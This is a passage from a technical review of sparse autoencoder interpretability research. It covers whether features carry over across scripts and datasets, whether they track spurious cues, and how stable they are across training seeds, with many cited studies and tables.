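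| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on the Serbian versions about four times as often as on the English paraphrases. Part of that gap comes from how the features were selected, because each had fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. At layer 16, features failed to fire almost equally often on both scripts, but at layer 53 they failed 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin. The two versions have the same language, words and meaning, so a feature that tracked only the content would respond to both in the same way.

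Even so, these features carry over to Serbian far better than chance. At layer 53 they fired on 65% of the Cyrillic versions, against about 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. But users can't tell from the labels that the features miss the other 35%.

Karne suggests that the training data explains the miss rates. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in a large collection of web text, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%, and by one estimate Latin script outnumbers Cyrillic on Serbian pages by about 70 to 30. The miss rates follow the same order, but this does not prove the explanation, because rarer forms also break into more tokens per word, which could cause the misses instead. Training two small models on Serbian text with opposite proportions of the scripts would distinguish between the two explanations.

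A miss can mean that the feature failed or that the label was wrong. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the rest, silence on the Serbian sentence was exactly what the label predicted, and the odd thing was that the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions. These features had carried something from English to Russian, just not what their labels described. Where the concept was present, the label was a fair description and the feature did not carry over. The miss rate therefore mixes faults in labels with faults in features, and it is not simply one minus sensitivity. (One person did the checking and could see which script had failed, so the percentages are rough.)

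Karne also read only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fires on the Serbian word for "mice" in the middle of a sentence, but not on the last token, counts as a miss. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by averaging the bridge feature's activation over the sentence. Reading every token might lower the miss rates considerably, but it would not obviously remove the difference between the scripts. Karne did not check whether another feature with a similar label fires in place of the missing one, as Bricken and colleagues found with the Arabic prefix "al-".

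### Features for a language itself

The Serbian results seem to conflict with those in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters and looked for features that fire mostly on one language. In most languages, the features for the original script and the Latin version overlapped by less than 0.3. For Hindi, just removing the accents from the Latin version gave a largely different set of features. Scrambling the word order often changed the features much less, with overlaps frequently above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese.

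The two findings are compatible because they concern different features. Verma and colleagues selected features that respond to one language and not others, which excludes any feature that tracks a topic across languages. Karne counted every feature active on a sentence. Karne adds that models rarely see text converted into Latin letters in this way, whereas both Serbian scripts are in everyday use, so the conversion changes both the script and how familiar the text is.

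Together, these results suggest that features for topics activate more consistently across scripts than features for languages do. A feature labeled "Hindi" may activate on Hindi texts about any subject but not on the same sentences written in Latin letters. It would be a reusable detector of Hindi in its usual script, so the label "Hindi" would be too broad.

### Parts of speech

Thousands of different words are nouns, so part of speech is another property that can stay the same while the words change. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3 8B on a corpus of about 250,000 tokens in which every word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. They trained simple classifiers to predict the tags from SAE feature activations, then looked for the smallest groups of features that would cover each category.

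Bondielli and colleagues found no single feature that stood for "noun" or "verb". For each part of speech, they ranked features by how strongly each one indicated that category, then added them to a group until 95% of the category's words activated at least one feature in it. The groups contained 498 features in total, and a classifier using only these predicted part-of-speech tags about as well as one using all the features.

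Such a classifier could succeed by memorising each word's tag. To test this, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random tag and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 88% to 54%. The classifier can evidently memorise a good deal, but it learns real categories much more easily than arbitrary ones, so the features contain information that groups different words together.

In another baseline, a classifier that used only the model's input embeddings, which represent each token before the model has processed any context, also reached 88%. The SAE features therefore did no better than information about the word itself, including its usual part of speech. The 34-point drop rules out arbitrary memorisation, but it doesn't show that features respond to a word's grammatical role in its sentence. Scoring only words such as "drink", which can be a noun or a verb, would test that directly.

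The groups also overlapped heavily. On new text, a word nearly always activated the group for its own category, but typically two or three other groups as well. A group can also cover a category, and so behave like a reusable concept, when each of its features is tied to particular words. For example, "the", "a" and a few other words make up most determiners, so a handful of word detectors would be enough to cover them. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the small size of such groups mainly to the small number of word forms in these categories.

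### From sets to single features

Jaccard overlap has the same ambiguity because it describes a whole set of active features. Suppose two texts each share 56% of their active features with the other, as the English and Russian texts above do. This could mean that 56% of the features are fully general and the rest never leave their language, or that every feature carries over about 56% of the time. The average overlap is the same in both cases, but only the first includes features that qualify as reusable concepts. Reporting how often each feature carries over would distinguish the two cases.

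Features that fire on nearly everything also inflate the overlap. In the worked example, suppose the 5 features shared by unrelated sentences fire on every text. Leaving them out lowers the overlap between translations from 0.43 to 0.30, and between unrelated sentences from 0.14 to zero. Subtracting the baseline corrects for this only roughly.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show how much such features can matter in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They matched Chinese and Russian academic conference terms to their English counterparts by comparing how strongly each term activated SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. Their method multiplies each feature's strength by $\log(N/(1+n))$, where *n* is the number of terms, out of *N*, on which the feature fires, so features that fire on every term count for almost nothing. They scored the matches by averaging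 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, which gives 1 for perfect matching.

| | Chinese to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, unweighted | 0.404 | 0.252 |
| SAE features, weighted by rarity | 0.754 | 0.765 |
| Random dictionary, weighted by rarity | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| The model's own activation vectors | 0.650 | 0.644 |

The weighting made the learned features better than the model's own vectors, so rare features do carry meaning across languages. But a dictionary of random directions, with the same weighting, beat the unweighted SAE. Much of the cross-language similarity is already present in the model's vectors, and almost any set of sparse directions will pick some of it up. Karne compared related sentences with unrelated ones but not trained dictionaries with random ones, so the Serbian overlaps could owe a good deal to the model and less to what the SAE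 learned. (Yang and colleagues compare strengths and Karne only counts firings, so the size of the effect may differ.)

Sets of active features also do not match some simple human judgements about meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* measured the Jaccard overlap between the feature sets of different words, mainly in the smallest Gemma 3 model. The overlaps sorted words into categories such as "bird" no better than the model's own vectors did, and they were almost unrelated to how typical people consider each member, such as a robin compared with a penguin. The paper also put adjectives in front of nouns and recorded the features active on the noun. Some of the noun's original features turned off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and should keep the features for "shovel" while adding others for "yellow". A TopK SAE at its limit has to drop some features to add others, but this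 also happened with SAEs that have no fixed limit.

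## New datasets and inserted cue words

Researchers often look for a feature that matches a chosen concept. They collect texts with and without the concept, run both sets through the SAE, and pick the features whose activation differs most between the sets. Such a feature may respond to any difference between the sets, including an unintended one.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for features that detect harmful requests. One of the best responded to question marks, because only their harmless examples contained questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human text fairly well by firing on punctuation. In that dataset, AI text tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. Another feature scored almost perfectly on four tasks, one about text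 length and three about the topic of news stories. They report that it tracked the length of the text in all four.

To expose such a cue, researchers have to separate it from the concept. They can test the feature on a new dataset where the cue no longer correlates with the concept, or insert the cue into texts that lack the concept.

### Probing under distribution shift

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks for Gemma 2 9B. For eight of these, the test data differed systematically from the training data. Three tasks changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logic. On this test data, a classifier that used a group of SAE features often performed worse than a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the activation vectors.

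One possible reason is that some features in the group tracked accidental cues. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top eight features for each of three tasks, had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and dropped the least relevant. They measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Dropping these features raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. The gains were far smaller than the losses when the data changed.

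The other possibility is that the relevant features themselves don't carry over. In one task, the classifier had to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best feature, labeled as relating to mentions of living rooms and parlors, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation, and not at all on the French one. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, fired in every language shown.

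However, the task was to detect a phrase, which a phrase detector does well. Nothing in the search favored a feature for the room itself, even if the dictionary contained one. None of the top eight features was a good candidate, since their AUCs in French ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. The highest AUC came from a feature described as being about laboratory equipment.

### Whether a question can be answered

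Translation keeps the concept fixed and changes its expression. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tried a concept that takes quite different forms in different datasets, namely whether a question is answerable. They searched 131,072 features at each of two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. For the search they used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. They then tested the best features on four other datasets:

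- IDK has questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage.
- Equations asks for the result of a calculation, such as *n* × *t*, where the value of one variable may be missing.
- Celebrity asks for the age of a person who is either a well-known actor or has a made-up name.

On new SQuAD questions, the best single features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. At the later of the two layers, some features matched the probe on IDK, and several features and the probe did well on the equations. The features did badly on BoolQ, but a few worked on the celebrity questions, where the probe failed. Results were generally worse at the earlier layer. Rewording the instruction in five ways made little difference to either method, so the features handled small changes in the prompt better than new kinds of question.

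When the researchers searched for features on BoolQ instead, transfer became considerably worse. They suspect the data is the cause, because BoolQ's unanswerable examples all pair a question with the passage from a similar question. A feature could succeed on them by detecting a mismatch between question and passage, which would not help with an equation.

Each dataset did have its own feature with over 80% accuracy. Luck can't explain this, because the best of 131,072 random classifiers would reach only about 60% on the smaller datasets. But at the earlier layer, the accurate features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities were not the ones the search on SQuAD had found. This resembles the BERT neurons that seemed to mean something different in each dataset, except that here the feature changes while the concept is supposed to stay the same.

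Heindrich and colleagues also found little similarity between the directions of the best features, while linear probes trained on different samples were very similar to each other. This is weak evidence that the features are tied to particular data. Low similarity is normal for features in the same dictionary, because two with nearly the same direction would be largely redundant, and probes trained on samples of the same data should resemble each other.

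It is also possible that Gemma has no single concept of answerability. An undefined variable and an unfamiliar name both make a question unanswerable, but a model could detect them in different ways. A feature for unfamiliar names could then be reusable and still fail on the equations.

### Why sparsity might favour cues

Several groups have reported SAE features for reasoning, a similarly broad concept. They typically compare text in which a model works through a problem with other text. The two also differ in style, since worked solutions are full of words such as "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that an SAE would tend to pick up these words even if the reasoning were also present in the activation vectors.

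In their model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", which is always present with strength *a*. The second part, *bg*, represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. Here *g* is a random mixture of the other *k* − 1 directions, with an average squared length of 1. All *k* directions are at right angles to each other, and the SAE already has a perfect dictionary containing each of them.

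With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best strategy is to reduce every strength by $\lambda/2$ and set anything smaller than that to zero. The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it loses only $\lambda/2$. The varying part has a typical strength of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, and most of it disappears. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length that survives is at most

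$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the varying part has 100 directions. Then the SAE keeps 80% of the cue's strength. The bound limits it to keeping 5% of the squared length of the varying part, and the exact average is about 1%. A TopK SAE has a similar bias, because it can keep only a few of the many small components.

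This result depends on assuming that reasoning spreads evenly over many directions. If each kind of reasoning step had its own direction and only a few were present at once, as in the theorems of Peng and colleagues, an SAE could represent the steps as easily as the cue. The argument therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning but does not show that reasoning is spread out this way in real models. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their experiments.

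### Inserting cue words

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages from each of two reasoning datasets and 1,000 from ordinary text, all 64 tokens long. One reasoning dataset, s1K, contains hard mathematics problems, and the other contains questions on many subjects. They scored each feature with Cohen's *d*, the difference in its average firing strength between two sets of passages, divided by the standard deviation. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the largest *d* as candidates.

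They then found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the passage, and counted only the most effective one. They called an effect large if *d* was at least 0.8, and small if it was between 0.2 and 0.5.

| Model | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with at least a small effect |
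|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

Across all 22 configurations, including two that ranked features differently, 43–96% of candidates activated after the insertion. Ma and colleagues give the range for all 22 as 45–90%, but that range comes from the 14 main configurations, which cover the first three models in the table. Both ranges include small effects, where average firing rises by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation. In the Gemma 2 models, few candidates showed a large effect.

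The experiment shows that many candidates are sensitive to cues, but it doesn't rule out that they also represent other things. For example, a feature's strength could increase by 2 when a cue word is present and by 3 when the text contains reasoning.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5 | 3 |
| Other text | 2 | 0 |

Inserting the cue into other text raises the feature's strength from 0 to 2, as it would for a feature that detects only the cue. The two features differ in the top right cell, where a pure cue detector would be at 0. Filling that cell requires reasoning text that lacks the cue. A language model may also treat "therefore" as evidence of an argument, as a human reader would, in which case even a real reasoning feature would respond to the inserted word.

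Ma and colleagues report average strengths for the candidate features from one layer of Gemma 3 12B. Inserting the cue words into ordinary text raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. The inserted words therefore account for almost all of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text in the mean, but only about a third of it in the median. A few strongly firing features may dominate the mean, so something besides the inserted tokens probably matters for the typical candidate.

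### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues next examined up to 20 candidates per configuration that had not responded to insertion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read examples on which a feature fired and guessed what the feature detected. It then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the feature's strongest reasoning examples in a different style. The result counted against the feature if the feature fired on a text without reasoning at more than half its maximum strength on reasoning text, or stayed below 5% of that maximum on a paraphrase. Gemini wrote five new texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds.

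In the 14 main configurations, Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. One feature that had fired on a plan to multiply 63 by 4 and then by 100 also fired on instructions for packing china that mentioned wrapping the plates separately. Another fired when someone worked out in the first person how many stickers Jane had left, but not when the same subtraction appeared in impersonal prose.

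The paraphrases test the missing case, reasoning without the cue, and features that do not activate on them do not track reasoning in general. Still, a count of zero passing features is hard to interpret without knowing how often a good feature would pass. The search can try up to 50 texts of each kind, and that many adversarial attempts may be enough to fool almost any detector. Running the same procedure on features for simpler concepts, such as the Arabic script feature, would provide a comparison. Some of the texts are also debatable, because deciding how to pack china step by step arguably involves reasoning.

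A feature that does not track reasoning may still be reusable rather than instance-bound. Gemini described one such feature as a detector of first-person planning, which fires when a writer sets out what "I" need to do first and next. It fired on arithmetic, a book review and a description of software. If Gemini's description is right, the feature tracks one property across varied subjects, and only its label as a reasoning feature is wrong. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast. They leave open whether some features mix cues with reasoning, or whether reasoning involves many features at once.

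They also tried steering Gemma 3 12B with each of the top three candidates at twice its maximum strength. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. None of the features improved reasoning, but this is weak evidence about what they represent. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that steering disrupted the model's output more generally.

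### Classifying unfamiliar images

A more favourable result comes from image models. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on activation vectors from three image models, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained one linear classifier on the SAE features and another on the original vectors, and tested both on four datasets with ImageNet's classes but different kinds of pictures. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the SAE features gained or lost relative to the original vectors.

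| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Pencil sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation, but the features did so in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. They lowered average accuracy across the four datasets for all three models. They also did worse for every model on paintings, cartoons and sculptures, which the researchers used to test abstraction.

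The gains on DINOv2 are still evidence that a sparse dictionary can help on unfamiliar data. An SAE without a sparsity penalty gave about the same results as the original vectors, so the larger number of features alone does not explain the gains. Olson and colleagues caution that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original vectors.

This test used the whole dictionary, so it doesn't show whether any single feature carries over. Some features covered broader groups than a single ImageNet class. In one late layer of DINOv2, 90 features each fired on several classes that together made up a complete group, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Random vectors almost never covered a group so completely. Checking whether the whale feature also fires on pencil sketches of whales would test reuse directly.

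### Whether the search or the dictionary is at fault

Heindrich and colleagues attribute much of the poor transfer to the search, which can miss good features even when the dictionary contains them. The overlap between Ma and colleagues' candidate lists partly supports this. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. Chance would produce less than one shared feature, but most of each list still depends on the dataset.

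*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also found a case where the rule for selecting features mattered more than the choice of SAE. In two Gemma models, only about 3–4% of the selected features met one of the study's criteria, and switching to a second SAE of a different size did not help. A different selection rule raised the share to 34% in one model and 39% in the other.

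Smith and colleagues also found evidence that the SAE is at fault. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and then tested the classifiers on requests from other datasets with new jailbreaks. Some of the harmless examples contained harmful text, for instance with an instruction to list synonyms for its key words. A linear probe on the activation vectors was almost perfect on the new data, with an AUC above 0.999. Single SAE features did much worse. Groups of about 20 features were nearly perfect on data like the training data but clearly worse than the probe on the new data.

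To avoid having to select features, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which includes every active feature. On familiar data, its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original vectors, but on the new data it was 0.048 lower. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the second gap to 0.039. A poor choice of features can't explain these gaps, but the two probes may have learned different cues from the training data. Applying the original probe, unchanged, to the reconstruction would show how much of the loss comes from missing information.

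Smith and colleagues also point out that an SAE may represent accidental cues just as well as the real concept. In that case, limiting a classifier to a few features would not stop it from relying on the cues, because the cues have their own features.

A control could separate the explanations by selecting features on several datasets at once and testing them on another that was not used for selection. For answerability, researchers could search for a feature that works on SQuAD, BoolQ and the equations, then test it on the celebrity questions. A linear probe trained on the same three datasets would show whether the activation vectors contain a general direction for the concept.

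| Best single feature on the held-back dataset | Linear probe on the held-back dataset | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works or fails | The search on one dataset was at fault |
| Fails | Works | The dictionary has no single general feature for the concept |
| Fails | Fails | The model may have no single general direction for the concept |

In the second case, a group of features might still represent the concept, so the search should also cover small groups. The third case is the least certain because a probe can fail to detect information that is present, as happened with new combinations in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic data.

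## Repeating the training with other random seeds and on other models

The random seed sets an SAE's weights at the start of training. Because the seed has nothing to do with the language model or the training text, there is only weak reason to think that a feature that appears under only some seeds is a unit the model itself uses, though the feature may still be useful. The cleanest test trains two SAEs on the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differ.

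### Matching features between runs

Reordering an SAE's features doesn't change what the SAE computes, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,001 in another. Researchers usually match features across runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

There are two common ways to pair features up. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in run A the most similar feature in run B, even if several features end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner of its own and makes the total similarity as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. The two methods can disagree, as in this small example of cosine similarities:

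| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Feature A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because that gives a total similarity of 1.3 instead of 1.1. If a match requires a similarity of 0.7, A2 counts as recovered under nearest-neighbour matching but not under one-to-one matching.

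The choice of matching method makes little difference on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of returning features with both methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of features matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%.

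The threshold matters more. Most studies use a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and one accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length, so matched features can differ a good deal.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter criterion that also covers the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this measure and two looser ones: the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, and the share of features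 whose similarity to their nearest neighbour is above 0.7.

The share of features that match between two SAEs can depend heavily on the matching criterion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one trained on 5 million activation vectors and the other on 500 million. For 67% of features, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner in the other SAE, but only 2% also had both similarities above 0.7.

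Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may be partly due to the shared seed.

### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

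They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in any given run, only about 1% (0.58^8) would have been missing from all eight, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. Features that fired often tended to appear in every run, while those that fired least often tended to appear in only one.

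Larger dictionaries and higher values of *k* lowered the share of features that SAEs had in common, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty had more in common than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Some features that did not reappear had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. A single run evidently misses some interpretable features, although features found in more runs had higher description scores on average.

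Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. They attribute the disagreement between runs to the training loss, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. Their conclusion about SAEs seems right for the dictionary as a whole, but less clearly right for the features that appeared in all nine runs, since something other than the starting weights must have determined those.

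### Stable and unstable features

To compare features that reappear across training runs with those that don't, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's.

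The average feature returned in about 75% of the other runs, but most features returned in either nearly all of them or almost none. The researchers call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all features | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Average share of tokens on which a feature fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
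| Descriptions containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The last two rows cover only features whose automatically written descriptions scored above 0.7. A typical unstable feature fired on the letters "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable features included one for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and one for words about peace and calm. Given 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 classified 100 other features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone, with 88% accuracy.

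Unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed *N* stable features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, then did the same with 4*N* unstable features to compensate for their rarer and weaker firing. Based on average firing rates, the unstable group should have fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group. Removing the unstable group still barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable group lowered it substantially. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the researchers fed the damaged reconstructions back into the model.

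These are averages over ordinary text, however. A feature that fires on a few tokens in a thousand could be important for those tokens and still hardly affect the average. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would need to remove a feature and measure the effect on the texts where it fires.

As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

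The type of SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable and reconstructed worst, which suggests a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, though not a strict one. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features explained as much variance (0.902) as a TopK SAE with 80 and had a third as many unstable features.

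Combining runs can also produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often across runs, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one. During that training, though, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Those directions evidently help with reconstruction, so they aren't just noise.

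### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

An average return rate of 75% means that two runs share about 75% of their features, so it can be compared with the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. However, the three figures come from different models, different parts of those models and dictionaries of different sizes. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match, which can only lower the share of features counted as common.

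The two studies' setups are most similar on Pythia 160M, where Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features. Depending on the layer, 53–57% of the features were stable. Since each stable feature reappears at least 95% of the time, two runs must share at least half of their features, compared with 42% for Paulo and Belrose. Model and dictionary size therefore can't explain the whole difference. Applying both studies' criteria to the same pair of SAEs would show how much of the difference comes from the criteria.

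The effect of dictionary size is less consistent than the results of Paulo and Belrose suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia. Any single figure for how many SAE features return therefore applies only to the training set-up that produced it.

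### Rotated axes

Two runs can disagree by describing the same part of activation space with different axes. For example, two SAE features might span the same plane in both runs, but with run B's pair of directions rotated 45 degrees from run A's.

| | First direction | Second direction | Strengths that give the point (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 3 |
| Run B | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 and 1.41 |

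Both runs use two active features to reproduce the point exactly, along with every other point whose direction lies between 45 and 90 degrees from run A's first axis. Outside that range, one of the runs would need a negative strength, which SAEs don't allow. If all the data lie within the range, the TopK training objective doesn't favor either pair of features. The two runs have different individual features that span the same plane.

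An L1 penalty is usually lower for one pair of axes than for the other. For the point (1, 3), the strengths add up to 4 in run A and about 4.24 in run B, so the penalty is lower with run A's axes. This may partly explain why SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that such penalties reduce the number of almost equally good solutions.

At 45 degrees, the similarity between the old and new axes is 0.71, which just passes the usual threshold. With more dimensions, a rotation can hide the agreement completely. In four dimensions, for example, four perpendicular axes can each have a similarity of 0.5 or -0.5 to every original axis, so none would count as a match.

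Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions to test whether rotation can make features unstable even when true features exist. Of the 100 true features, 80 had directions spread over the whole space and 20 shared a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed. The features in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself reasonably well. Like directions that tile a circle, these 20 do not meet the read-back condition in the uniqueness theorems of Peng and colleagues.

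The directions of unstable features in GPT-2 show some of the same signs, and are less spread out than those of stable features. Measured by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses, unstable features occupied about 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and stable ones about 80%. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one run also described those of other runs almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked nearly as well on another.

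So unstable features come from a reproducible region of activation space, but the region is large. A random subspace with 500 of the 768 dimensions would capture about 65% of the squared length of an average direction, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The classifier is better evidence, because it can recognise a feature only if the feature lies in a particular region. Gerasimov and colleagues say the artificial data show how rotation could produce unstable features, but don't show that it produces all the unstable features in real models. Rotation is an especially natural explanation for concepts that vary continuously, such as dates.

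### Whether a returning feature does the same thing

All of these counts compare directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, or have directions at right angles and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. They also show, under the simplifying assumption that the rest of the network responds linearly, that the effects of removing two features can't be more similar than the features' firing patterns, so features that fire on different inputs can't have the same effect, however close their directions are.

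In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in each of three settings and matched their features one-to-one by decoder direction. For each matched pair, Li removed one feature and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with its partner. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

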